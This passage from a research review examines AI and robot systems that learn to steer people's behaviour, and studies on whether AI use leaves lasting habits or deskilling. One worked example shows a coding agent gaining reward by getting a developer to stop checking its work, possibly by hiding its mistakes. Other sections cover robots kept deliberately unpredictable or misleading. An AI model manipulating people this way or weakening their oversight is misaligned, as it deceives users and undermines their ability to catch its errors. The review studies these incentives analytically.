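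Some products already adjust their own timing. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes an assistant, used by working developers, that changes how long it waits before offering code according to how they react. One purpose is to keep developers from dismissing suggestions unread, which they often do when suggestions come too soon. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) reports that delays based on feedback raised the share of suggestions developers accepted from 4.9 to 18.6 percent over two months.

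### Side effects and optimization

The agent that leaves the tests unwritten steers the developer as a side effect of how it does the job. Perhaps its designers never gave it a way to run tests. Steering can also come from an optimizer, such as a training process that strengthens whatever earns more reward. If some actions change what people do next in a way that raises the reward, the optimizer will tend to find those actions. The adjustable delay falls between these two cases. Its designers chose the only thing the system could vary, and feedback then adjusted the delay toward values that got more suggestions accepted.

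Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, define influence formally. A robot's behavior is influential if it earns more reward on average than the robot's initial behavior and leads the person to behave differently. The definition doesn't depend on whether the person gains or loses.

The definition also covers some coincidences. If a coding agent became better at programming, it would earn more reward, and the developer might start reading its drafts less closely. This would meet both conditions even if none of the extra reward came from the change in her reading. To find out where the reward comes from, a researcher can pair the AI with a partner whose behavior is fixed. If the extra reward disappears, it must have come from changing what people do.

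An optimizer may also steer people to learn about them. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that act to put a person in situations where the person's next move shows what they want. A coding agent could do something similar by offering two drafts and recording which one the developer keeps.

### Why changing a person's strategy earns reward

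Much of the research on this kind of steering builds on Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*. They assume that the other party follows a strategy, called z, that sums up how they behave during one interaction. A driver's z might be to follow the car ahead or to overtake it. The AI cannot observe z and has to infer it from what the other party does. Between interactions, z can change in response to the AI's behavior:

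z(i+1) ~ f(z(i), τ(i))

Here i numbers the interactions, τ(i) is the record of what happened in interaction i, and ~ means that the next strategy is drawn at random from a distribution that depends on both. The AI's reward in each interaction depends on z. An AI trained to maximize its total reward over many interactions therefore has an incentive to act now in ways that lead to a higher-reward z later, even without a separate reward for influencing people.

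Suppose a coding agent earns 6 points in a session when a developer checks every step, and 10 when she checks only the finished work. By explaining its plan at length in the first session, the agent could lose 2 points but lead her to check only the finished work in later sessions. If training counts each session separately, explaining is the worse choice, because it earns 4 points instead of 6. Over n sessions, though, the agent earns 4 + 10(n − 1) points if it explains and 6n if it doesn't. Explaining earns more after just two sessions, 14 points compared with 12, and after 20 sessions the totals are 194 and 120.

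Training often counts later rewards for less, multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each interaction that passes. In an open-ended series of sessions, the explanation costs 2 points now and gains 4 in every later session, so it pays if

4γ / (1 − γ) > 2

which holds whenever γ is greater than one third. The calculation would come out the same if the agent got her to stop checking by hiding its mistakes, provided that this also cost 2 points. It would apply, too, if she were one of the people whose ratings train the AI.

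Xie and colleagues train a neural network to compress the record of the last interaction into eight numbers, which represent the predicted z. A second network has to use those numbers to predict what will happen in the next interaction, including the rewards, so the numbers come to carry information about the other party's strategy. The robot then chooses its actions based on the current situation and the predicted z.

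In one experiment, two robot arms played air hockey. One arm shot the puck, always aiming away from where the other had last blocked, and the blocking arm earned a bonus for blocks on the left. After training, the blocker stopped 91 percent of shots, compared with 44 percent for a standard learning algorithm that had no model of the opponent's strategy. It also got its opponent to shoot left 41 percent of the time. Since the shooter had to change its aim after every shot, it could not have shot left much more than half the time. When the blocker's training counted only rewards from the current interaction, shots were spread evenly between left, middle and right.

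The opponent in that experiment was a robot that followed a fixed rule. Xie and colleagues had hoped to test the full method on people, but the blocking robot had learned to use the edges of its paddle and failed when human shots were imperfect. A human expert instead played against the version that did not try to influence its opponent, which blocked 29 of 40 shots.

People differ, and the same person may respond differently next week. In *RILI*, Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) dealt with this by training a robot on several kinds of simulated partner, so that it could infer from the last few interactions which kind it was facing. They then tested it on 18 people. A robot arm pushed four colored blocks across a table, and the person stacked them into a tower. The robot earned more reward the closer the tower came to a target that the researchers never revealed to the person.

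In an experiment by Parekh and colleagues, each person built 35 towers with a robot. The robot learned to space out the blocks so that people took the nearest first. Over the last five towers, it earned significantly more than a robot using an earlier method, which often left all the blocks at a similar distance. The nearest block works like a default because people have to reach past it to take any other. But the researchers had told each participant which rule to build by, such as from the top down. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can exploit a rule a person already follows, which is easier than giving them a new one.

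*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) describes a computer game of tag in which people had more freedom. The 22 players chose where on a circle to hide, and an agent that could not see them tried to reach the spot. Over 15,000 rounds, it caught people 37 percent more often than an agent using Xie's method. The agent began each round in the upper half of the circle, so players who hid there were easier to catch. In the last 1,000 rounds, players hid there significantly more often than they did against the other agent. The agent therefore changed where people hid even though they were trying to get away from it. It kept learning throughout the game, so it did not do this with a single fixed strategy.

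### Learning to steer from recordings of people

The agent in the tag game needed thousands of rounds with people, which would be impractical or unsafe in many settings. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) therefore asked whether an agent could learn how to steer a human partner by studying recordings of people working with each other. They used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver it. Pairs often do badly because each cook takes the next available job, even when the other is better placed to do it.

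For one experiment, the researchers recorded 25 games of 1,200 steps each. In five of them, one player had a side task, unknown to the other, of moving ingredients onto counters for a small reward, which added some unusual behavior to the recordings. The researchers then changed the scoring, for example by doubling the reward when the agent's human partner delivered the soup, and trained the agent on the recorded games with the new scores.

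The training method estimates the total reward likely to follow each action a in each situation s, written Q(s, a). These estimates let it combine pieces of different games. In one game, a player changes their mind about serving and puts a plate down on a counter. In another, a player who was busy with something else notices a plate beside them, picks it up and serves the soup. The method learns from the first game that a plate can be left on a counter, and from the second that a plate near the partner is likely to lead to reward. It therefore gives a high value to leaving a plate near the partner, although no player in the recordings had used a plate that way. The method also lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the recordings, because the recordings give little evidence about what follows them.

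Ten people then played with the trained agents, in 30 games of 400 steps for each kitchen and each training method. The agent scored higher than agents that imitated the recordings, even those that imitated only the ten best games. It also scored higher than an agent trained with simulated partners. In one game it left a plate near its partner and went to fetch ingredients. The partner dropped the onion they were carrying, took the plate and served the soup.

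In a further experiment, soups made only of tomatoes earned double, and the agent could stand between its partner and the onions. This agent also estimated its partner's strategy from the partner's last few moves. It blocked partners heading for the onions and went back to its own work once they turned toward the tomatoes. It scored higher than agents that ignored the partner's recent behavior, and higher than one that had the same information but didn't separately estimate strategy.

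Hong and colleagues then paired all the agents with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. The agents did about equally well with this partner, so the better scores with people must have come from people changing what they did. Rewards were also much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, which the researchers take as a sign that partners had adopted a better strategy. This is weaker evidence, because the pots start empty and nobody can deliver soup until some has cooked. The games were also short, and the researchers did not check whether people kept choosing tomatoes with a different partner.

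### When steering wears off

Someone who meets the same AI again and again has time to work out what it is doing. Sagheb and colleagues studied this with a simulated autonomous car that earned reward for slowing people down:

r = −v − 10c

where v is the speed of the person's car and c is 1 if the cars collide and 0 otherwise. The drivers earned points for covering distance, staying on the road and avoiding collisions, so apart from not crashing, their aims were opposed to the car's.

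Forty-five people took part online, where they watched the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Ten others drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone met the car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The simulator drivers first practiced on empty roads until they scored like experts, so any later improvement probably didn't come just from better driving.

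The car got people to yield at first. By the last encounter, online participants were passing it significantly more often on the highway and at the intersection. They showed no significant change at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at first, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. The simulator drivers, however, covered more distance by the end in all three settings.

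The car planned each encounter as if people would always slow down when it merged in front of them. That was roughly true for the first few encounters, but then drivers learned to expect the merge and found ways around it.

### A car that plans for people to adapt

Sagheb and colleagues conclude that a robot needs a model of how people adapt to it. They keep z for the person's current strategy and add φ for the rules by which the person changes strategy. In simplified form,

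z(t+1) = g(z(t), φ(t), a(t))

φ(t+1) = h(φ(t), a(t))

where a(t) is what the car and the driver do at time t. A driver who brakes after a merge has changed z. A driver who has seen many merges and now speeds up to prevent the next one has changed φ. Earlier methods amount to assuming that φ never changes. The new method keeps a range of guesses about both quantities, updates them by watching the driver, and picks actions for their effect on later encounters as well as the present one. The car may decide not to merge today because another merge would push the driver toward getting around it.

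The full calculation is often too slow for a real robot, so the researchers gave a drone a shortcut that rewards it for keeping people unsure of its aims. Eleven people carried blocks across a room while the drone repeatedly crossed their path. They had 25 encounters with a version that always gave way at the same distance and 25 with one that switched at random between giving way early and giving way only at close range. The unpredictable version spent significantly less time backing up, which means people let it go first more often. With the predictable version, people seemed to insist on going first more as the session went on, but the trend was not statistically significant.

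The full method was tested in the driving simulator with 20 people. Each person encountered each of three cars 60 times, half on a highway and half at an intersection. One car used the old planner, another used the old planner with random noise added to its movements, and the third used the model of adaptation. All three influenced drivers at the start, but only the car with the model of adaptation still influenced them at the end. People covered less distance alongside it in both settings. It had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection, but about as many as the car with random noise on the highway. Drivers found it the hardest of the three to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more.

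Random noise was not enough to keep the influence going, so the car had to be unpredictable in a useful way. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) first reported the 55-driver study in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. They acknowledged that robots may mislead people to stop them from fully anticipating what comes next.

A car that acts to keep its influence over human drivers loses some of their trust. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people drove beside three versions of a merging car, for 20 merges each. A predictable car that signaled its willingness to yield got a median trust rating of 5 out of 7, but drivers took more and more advantage of it. A car built only to keep its influence held drivers back, but its median rating was 2. A car that switched between the two styles held drivers back about as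 well as the influence-only car and got a rating of 3.

Mun and colleagues also found in simulation that an assertive but predictable car was no better at holding drivers back than the yielding car. This suggests that influence depends on being hard to predict. But they programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when unsure about the car and aggressive when sure, so the finding partly follows from that assumption.

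### When people have no reason to resist

The drivers who worked around the car had a good reason to, since they lost points by yielding and could see their score on the screen. In Overcooked, the person and the agent shared a reward, so taking the plate helped both. Perhaps people learn to work around steering that goes against their interests but keep responding to steering that also benefits them. None of these experiments compared the two directly, and the driving and cooking studies also differed in the task, the AI and the number of separate encounters. A fair test would use the same car on the same roads and vary only whether drivers gained or lost points by yielding.

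*Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?* (2026) reports on one man who ran 11 kilometers over five sessions with a robot that sets the pace for runners. His ratings of its helpfulness and his trust in it stayed about the same, as one would expect if people don't resist being steered toward a goal they already have. But one runner over five sessions is only a little evidence.

Daily work with an assistant looks more like the cooking task than the driving task, because a developer usually wants the software finished, and doing the step the agent has left for her speeds that up. If the comparison holds, she has little reason to work around the agent, and its influence on her could last much longer than the car's influence on the drivers. This is an inference from studies of people using games and simulators, not doing their jobs.

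The inference is weakest where the harm is hard to see. The drivers saw at once what they lost by yielding. A developer who accepts a suggestion because it arrived at a convenient moment may not discover the fault in it for weeks. Wang and colleagues found that people often underestimated how much the AI summaries had influenced them, which would make the effect hard to correct for. So people may also fail to adapt to steering that harms them, if the harm is slow or hidden. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong objective could steer people into doing worse, citing recommender systems that lead people to waste time on social media.

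This kind of influence is not yet a habit, because a habit would continue after it had stopped helping. A driver who slows down because a car has cut in is reacting to the car, and a cook may take the nearby plate because it is useful. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) argues that companion robots that give reminders and anticipate needs may gradually structure people's routines, and that the effects of short encounters are easier to reverse. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it.

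Steering can, however, supply the repetition that a habit needs, and predictable steering probably suits habits better than unpredictable steering. Bouton's rats formed habits when pressing the lever had a reliable result. The car that kept its influence by being hard to predict gave drivers a reason to keep watching it, so it probably provided poor conditions for a habit. An assistant provides much better conditions if it leaves the same useful step to the same person every afternoon, with the same result each time.

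## What stays with people when the AI is taken away?

The cooking and driving experiments ended with the AI still present, so they could not test whether its influence lasts after it is removed. An ideal study would randomly assign some people to work with an AI for months, remove it, wait a few weeks, and then observe what they do when the old response no longer helps. No published study seems to do all of this. Most of the randomized experiments lasted a single session, while the studies that followed people at work for months did not randomly assign who used the AI.

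### Repeating an AI's mistakes

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) invented a disease and asked people to diagnose it from pictures of tissue, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half of the participants learned that more dark cells than light ones meant the patient was sick, and the other half learned the opposite rule. Participants had to sort at least five of six practice samples correctly before starting, so everyone was able to do the task.

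In the second of Vicente and Matute's three experiments, 199 people sorted 60 samples. Of these people, 100 saw a label above each picture giving the verdict of a fictitious AI. The label was right for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, all of which were 40 percent dark and 60 percent light. Both groups then immediately sorted 25 more samples without labels.

With the AI's labels, the assisted group misjudged 35 percent of the 40/60 samples, compared with 6 percent for the group without labels. Once everyone worked alone, the error rates were 18 and 5 percent. The gap between the groups therefore shrank from 29 percentage points to 13, and the remaining gap was about half a standard deviation.

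In the third experiment, 197 people judged 40 samples with the AI's labels and another 40 alone, and on-screen messages showed when the AI was off. Those who had the labels first misjudged 37 percent of the 40/60 samples with the AI and 33 percent without it, a drop too small to be statistically significant. Those who started alone misjudged only 7 percent, then 37 percent once the labels appeared. Practicing alone first doesn't seem to have protected people from the AI's errors, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to.

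Lost skill does not explain these results well. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI later misjudged only 2 percent of the samples that were 60 percent dark, even though these are as hard to judge as samples that are 40 percent dark. Someone who had lost the ability to compare the colors, or had stopped looking closely to save effort, should have made mistakes on both kinds of sample. Trust in the AI's advice cannot fully explain the errors either, because the AI was no longer giving any.

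But the participants may have come to believe what they had learned from the labels. Some of the samples they sorted alone had exactly as many dark cells as light ones, so neither answer was correct. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI gave an average of 2.9 answers that matched its bias on the five balanced samples, compared with 2.2 in the other group. In the third, the averages were 3.7 and 2.7. Vicente and Matute think people had learned a new rule for sorting samples. They also consider whether people needed time to start looking carefully again, but then the errors should have faded as people worked alone, and in the third experiment the errors did not fade.

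Someone who applies a mistaken rule is still trying to get the right answer, like the students in Molinero's experiments who kept pressing because they thought it still earned rewards. To distinguish a learned rule from a habit, Vicente and Matute would have had to tell participants which samples the AI got wrong and then test them again. More than half of the assisted group in the second experiment said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, but they may not have known which samples it got wrong.

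The paper also describes the influence as long-term, but the test came directly after the training, so the experiments can show only that the errors continued for the rest of the session.

### Teaching an AI to be fair

People can also change their behavior because of what they believe about an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, payouts were between $1 and $6, and each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants.

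Treiman and colleagues told some participants that their choices would train an AI to propose splits of money. These participants were more likely to refuse unfair splits, even though refusing cost them money and whether or not they could benefit from the AI's training themselves. The researchers later invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would not train an AI this time. Those who had trained the AI before continued to refuse unfair splits more often. The abstract gives neither the size of the effect nor the interval between the two rounds.

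The researchers concluded that the new behavior had become habitual, and Ho told Communications of the ACM that "the changes persisted over time." The second round somewhat resembles an outcome devaluation test, because refusing an offer no longer taught the AI anything. But refusing still denied money to someone who had made a stingy offer, which many people want to do even when no AI is involved, so the outcome was only partly devalued.

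Kool himself suggested another explanation to Washington University in St. Louis, that the experiment may simply have brought out people's existing tendency to reject unfair offers. On this view, hearing about the AI made participants think about fairness, and they were still thinking about it when they came back. A year later, in *Do people think fast or slow when training AI* (2025), the same researchers wrote that it was still unknown whether people who train an AI act intuitively, out of social norms, or deliberately, for their own gain. A comparison group that had only read a reminder about fairness would help test Kool's explanation. If its members also kept rejecting low offers, there would be little reason to call the behavior a habit.

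In these experiments, people changed their own behavior to influence the AI, and the change continued after that purpose was gone. The AI did not steer them. Similarly, a programmer who knows that a coding agent learns from her choices might start refusing sloppy drafts to teach it, then find that she has become stricter with her colleagues' drafts too.

### Ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants solved 15 problems with fractions. One group had a chatbot for the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay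 did not depend on how many they got right.

The second trial repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

| Trial | People analyzed | Solved: after AI help | Solved: no AI | Skipped: after AI help | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
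| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The differences in solving were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations, all statistically significant. The difference in skipping was significant in the first and third trials but not in the second, which was the largest trial.

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by copying from the chatbot. The rule removed 26 percent of the group without AI and only 3 percent of the group with it, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second trial, the researchers tested everyone on easy fractions before the AI appeared and used those results to decide whom to remove.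 They also gave the comparison group a sidebar that disappeared when the other group's chatbot did. The gap between the groups' solve rates fell from 17 percentage points to 6.

Some of the lasting effect may come from skill that the AI group never gained. The comparison group had just worked through a series of problems on their own and had seen the correct solution after each mistake. People who copied answers missed most of that practice. In the second trial, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems and skipped 13 percent. The 27 percent who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, about the same as people who never had the chatbot. These groups had done similarly well on the easy fractions at the start, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in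 other ways, such as how much they cared about the task.

The extra skipping is harder to explain by missed practice alone, since a wrong answer cost nothing. It is also unlikely to be a habit. The whole session took about 13 to 15 minutes, and on the simplified habit curve a person has covered only about 4 percent of the distance to the plateau after one day. Even if each of the 12 assisted problems counted as a full day, the figure would be

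1 − e^(−0.045 × 12) ≈ 0.42

or 42 percent. That is generous, because repetitions packed into a short time seem to count for less than repetitions spread over days. People in the AI group had also skipped less than the others while the chatbot was there, so they had not been practicing the response that later increased. What they had practiced was asking the chatbot, and they could no longer do that.

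Liu and colleagues suggest that a few minutes of instant answers change how long people think a problem should take, so working alone feels slower and harder. That would be a change in preference, in the terms used earlier. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. The trials did not measure either of these directly. The researchers say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days, because the test began as soon as the AI was gone.

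A 2026 writing experiment suggests the same change in preference. According to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, Yidan Yin and her co-authors recruited about 270 people who worked in human resources, communications and management. In the first task, some wrote by hand, some developed their own ideas with an AI, and some copied and pasted the AI's text. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

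After the first task, people who had copied from the AI felt nearly 20 percent less ownership of the text than those who had written it themselves. They also rated the work as nearly 10 percent less meaningful and were about 10 percent less confident that they could do it alone. But they enjoyed the task more and were happier with the result. When they had to write the second text themselves, they were 21 percent less satisfied with it than people who had written both texts without AI. Their confidence and sense of meaning stayed lower too. People who had used the AI to work on their own ideas scored close to those who had not used it.

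So the same task seemed worse to people who had just seen it done without effort, much as Liu and colleagues' explanation would predict. But Yin's team measured how people felt about writing, and Penn State does not report whether they wrote differently. The experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, which is too short to support the university's suggestion that returning to work without AI does not easily undo the damage.

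Other experiments show that practicing with an AI can leave people better off. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), people who practiced writing with an AI tool put in less effort than people who practiced without it, but improved more on a writing test the next day. They also improved more than people who received feedback from experienced human editors. Liu and colleagues cite a trial in which high school students did worse in mathematics after practicing with a chatbot, but the harm was smaller when the chatbot worked more like a tutor. The students with the tutor-like chatbot resemble the participants in Liu's second trial who asked for hints. How people use an AI during practice may matter more than whether they use one.

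### Doctors on days without AI

Habits take longer to form than any of these experiments lasted, and the best-known study of longer exposure comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Some clinics now use an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

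*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Afterward, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

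Before the doctors began using the AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 percent. Afterward, on days without it, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. That is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower than before.

The drop is large and matters to patients, but the AI may not have caused all of it, or any of it. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out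 that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. The detection rate also fell most in the two clinics where it had been highest, which often happens by chance after an unusually good period.

Another result in the paper suggests that loss of skill may not fully explain the drop in detection. In the second period, doctors who had the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, below the 28.4 percent they had found before they had any AI. This difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because the doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working without it. But a heavier workload, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also lower detection rates both with and without AI.

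If the AI did cause the drop, it could have done so in several ways. Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors had moved their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, such as making sure they saw the whole bowel wall. Budzyń and colleagues mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when the AI was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for a marker could easily keep doing so after the AI is switched off, because the room, camera and screen that cue the habit would still be there.

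The study does not show which of these explanations is right. It has no eye-tracking data and no data on how long doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether they were making less effort. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and two of his co-authors describe their own work as "hypothesis-generating."

The Polish doctors had also never stopped using the AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues took it away completely in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of five millimeters or more. This differs from the Polish measure and depends on the doctor's own estimate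 of size.

Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before the AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it was taken away. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' final rate was no different from their starting rate, so the AI had helped them only while they were using it.

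For the experienced doctors, the colonoscopies in the last phase took place on average about four months after those with AI, and for the others about six months after. Any brief decline in the first days after the AI was removed may not show up in the average. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish and Norwegian results could both be right, because unaided detection might get worse while doctors regularly use the AI and recover once it is gone.

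The two studies' results are also closer than they look. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterward were 0.93 times what they had been, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. A decline of 15 or 20 percent in the odds is compatible with both. The AI also did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' results even when it was on, so they may have largely ignored it, which would have given them little reason to become dependent on it.

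The Norwegian study has weaknesses of its own. All the doctors went through the three phases in the same order, so ordinary improvement with time could have hidden a loss, especially among the less experienced. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The averages also hide a lot of variation. Three doctors in each group found fewer polyps at the end than at the start.

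Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after a clinic introduced it, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal." But doctors would probably improve over three years anyway. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists only one study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI, the Polish one. Given that study and the Norwegian results, a temporary decline while the AI is in regular use seems possible, but there is no good evidence of a lasting one.

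### Two weeks without an assistant

Another randomized trial took AI away from people who already used it every day. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 ChatGPT users in the United States. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages from any device. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, and only 3 percent of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

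The main outcomes were social and psychological. Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and reported meeting more people in person. Their general well-being and mood did not change significantly.

Losing AI did little to disrupt people's days, which is the more interesting result for the question of lasting habits. Time spent working did not differ significantly between the groups, and the gap did not grow or shrink over the two weeks. Zhao and colleagues asked people in the fourteen-day group how their social lives had changed. In about 8 percent of the answers, people said they had turned to others for something they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or developing ideas with colleagues. The differences between the groups in how many people they talked to each day, and for how long,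 grew over the two weeks.

So at least some people found other ways of getting help within days, which suggests that their routines around the AI did not stop them from managing without it. But people can work the same hours and get less done, and the researchers did not measure the quantity or quality of their work. The trial also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out those who depended on it most. Of the people in the fourteen-day group who stayed until the end, 19 percent broke the rules at some point.

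Two weeks after the ban ended, 442 participants answered another survey. Those who had gone without AI for fourteen days were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the others. They also reported spending less time using AI than the one-day group, by 0.43 standard deviations. But the ChatGPT usage records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or time. Either people had cut back on other assistants, or they used AI more than they thought, or the records covered too few people to reveal a real difference.

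If most people did go back to using ChatGPT as before, habit and usefulness could explain it equally well. The tasks that had prompted people to ask the AI were still there when the ban ended, which could have revived a habit, but people who return to a tool because it saves them time would leave the same records. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had used ChatGPT for longer had a larger drop in loneliness, and suggest that AI may have become more deeply embedded in their routines. The number of minutes people used it each day made no difference, although more repetition per day should also strengthen a habit.

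### The longest gap

Two weeks is the longest stated interval after which any of these studies found that a change had lasted. That change came from giving up AI, and its clearest effect was that people felt less lonely. The longest stated interval for something people picked up while working with an AI is one day, in the experiment where practice with an AI improved people's writing. The copied diagnoses, skipped fractions and lower satisfaction with one's own writing all appeared within the same session as the AI. The Norwegian doctors are the only group that researchers followed for months after taking an AI away, and as a group they were about as good at finding polyps as before.

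None of the studies includes a proper test for habit. Treiman and colleagues came closest, because they removed one reason for the behavior and people carried on, but another reason remained. The other researchers did not check whether a specific cue triggered the response automatically, or whether people would keep responding after learning that it no longer helped.

The colonoscopy clinics would be a good place to test this. Their doctors repeat the same examination many times in front of the same screen, and the AI can be on one day and off the next. Researchers could remind a doctor that the AI is off, allow extra time, and track the doctor's eye movements. If the doctor's eyes still moved less than they did before the AI was introduced, but moved normally again when the picture appeared on an unfamiliar screen, habit would be the most likely explanation.

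## Do the shared routines of teams and workplaces change too?

The experiments that took an AI away tested people one at a time, but most people work with colleagues, who come to rely on one another's ways of working. Suppose an AI assistant takes notes at a team's weekly planning meetings and posts a list of who has agreed to do what. After a few months, nobody else takes notes, and everyone finds their tasks on the list. A team member who dislikes the list can stop reading it, but her colleagues will keep giving her work through it and assume she has seen it.

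### What holds a team routine in place

A personal habit needs only a person and a cue, whereas in a team routine one person's action is the cue for the next person's. Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, define organizational routines as "multi-actor, interlocking, reciprocally-triggered sequences of actions." They had pairs of people play a card game until each pair settled into a pattern, and concluded that each player had stored their own part of it in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things such as riding a bicycle. Procedural memory works quickly, and people struggle to put its contents into words.

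Cohen (2012) argues in *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action* that team routines are fast, slow to fade and prone to start in the wrong situation because they rest on individual habits with the same properties. He recalls that experienced players in a card game readied their next card while waiting for a move they knew their partner was about to make. One of his favorite examples is from the Cuban missile crisis, when a shipload of Russian soldiers had orders to land at Havana in civilian clothes to avoid notice. They put on the clothes, then formed neat ranks on the dock and marched away.

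People also keep to a routine because others expect them to. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) argue that people who carry out a routine together develop shared understandings of what each will do, and that these understandings keep the routine stable while letting it adapt.

A simple game shows how strong the hold of expectations can be. Two partners each choose option A or option B without talking, and they score only if they choose the same one. At first both options are worth 1 point, and the partners settle on A. Later, B becomes worth b points. Someone who thinks their partner will choose A with probability p earns p points on average by staying with A, and b(1 − p) by switching. Switching alone therefore pays only if

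b > p / (1 − p)

If p is 0.9, B must be worth more than nine times as much as A. Colleagues can talk, so they can agree to switch together, but somebody has to suggest it and the others have to go along.

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, used a similar game to test whether such a pattern survives a change of task. They put the members of 23 pairs in separate rooms and showed them each other's choices after every try. In some situations two options worked equally well, so the partners had to settle on one. After five tries, the pairs moved on to a new task. On their first attempt, they coordinated much better where the same two options still worked than where a different two did. The pairs had carried over a convention, meaning one of several workable solutions that they had happened to settle on. The second task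 followed immediately and both partners were people, so the experiment can't show how long a convention lasts or whether people would do the same with an AI.

### Email changed and meetings did not

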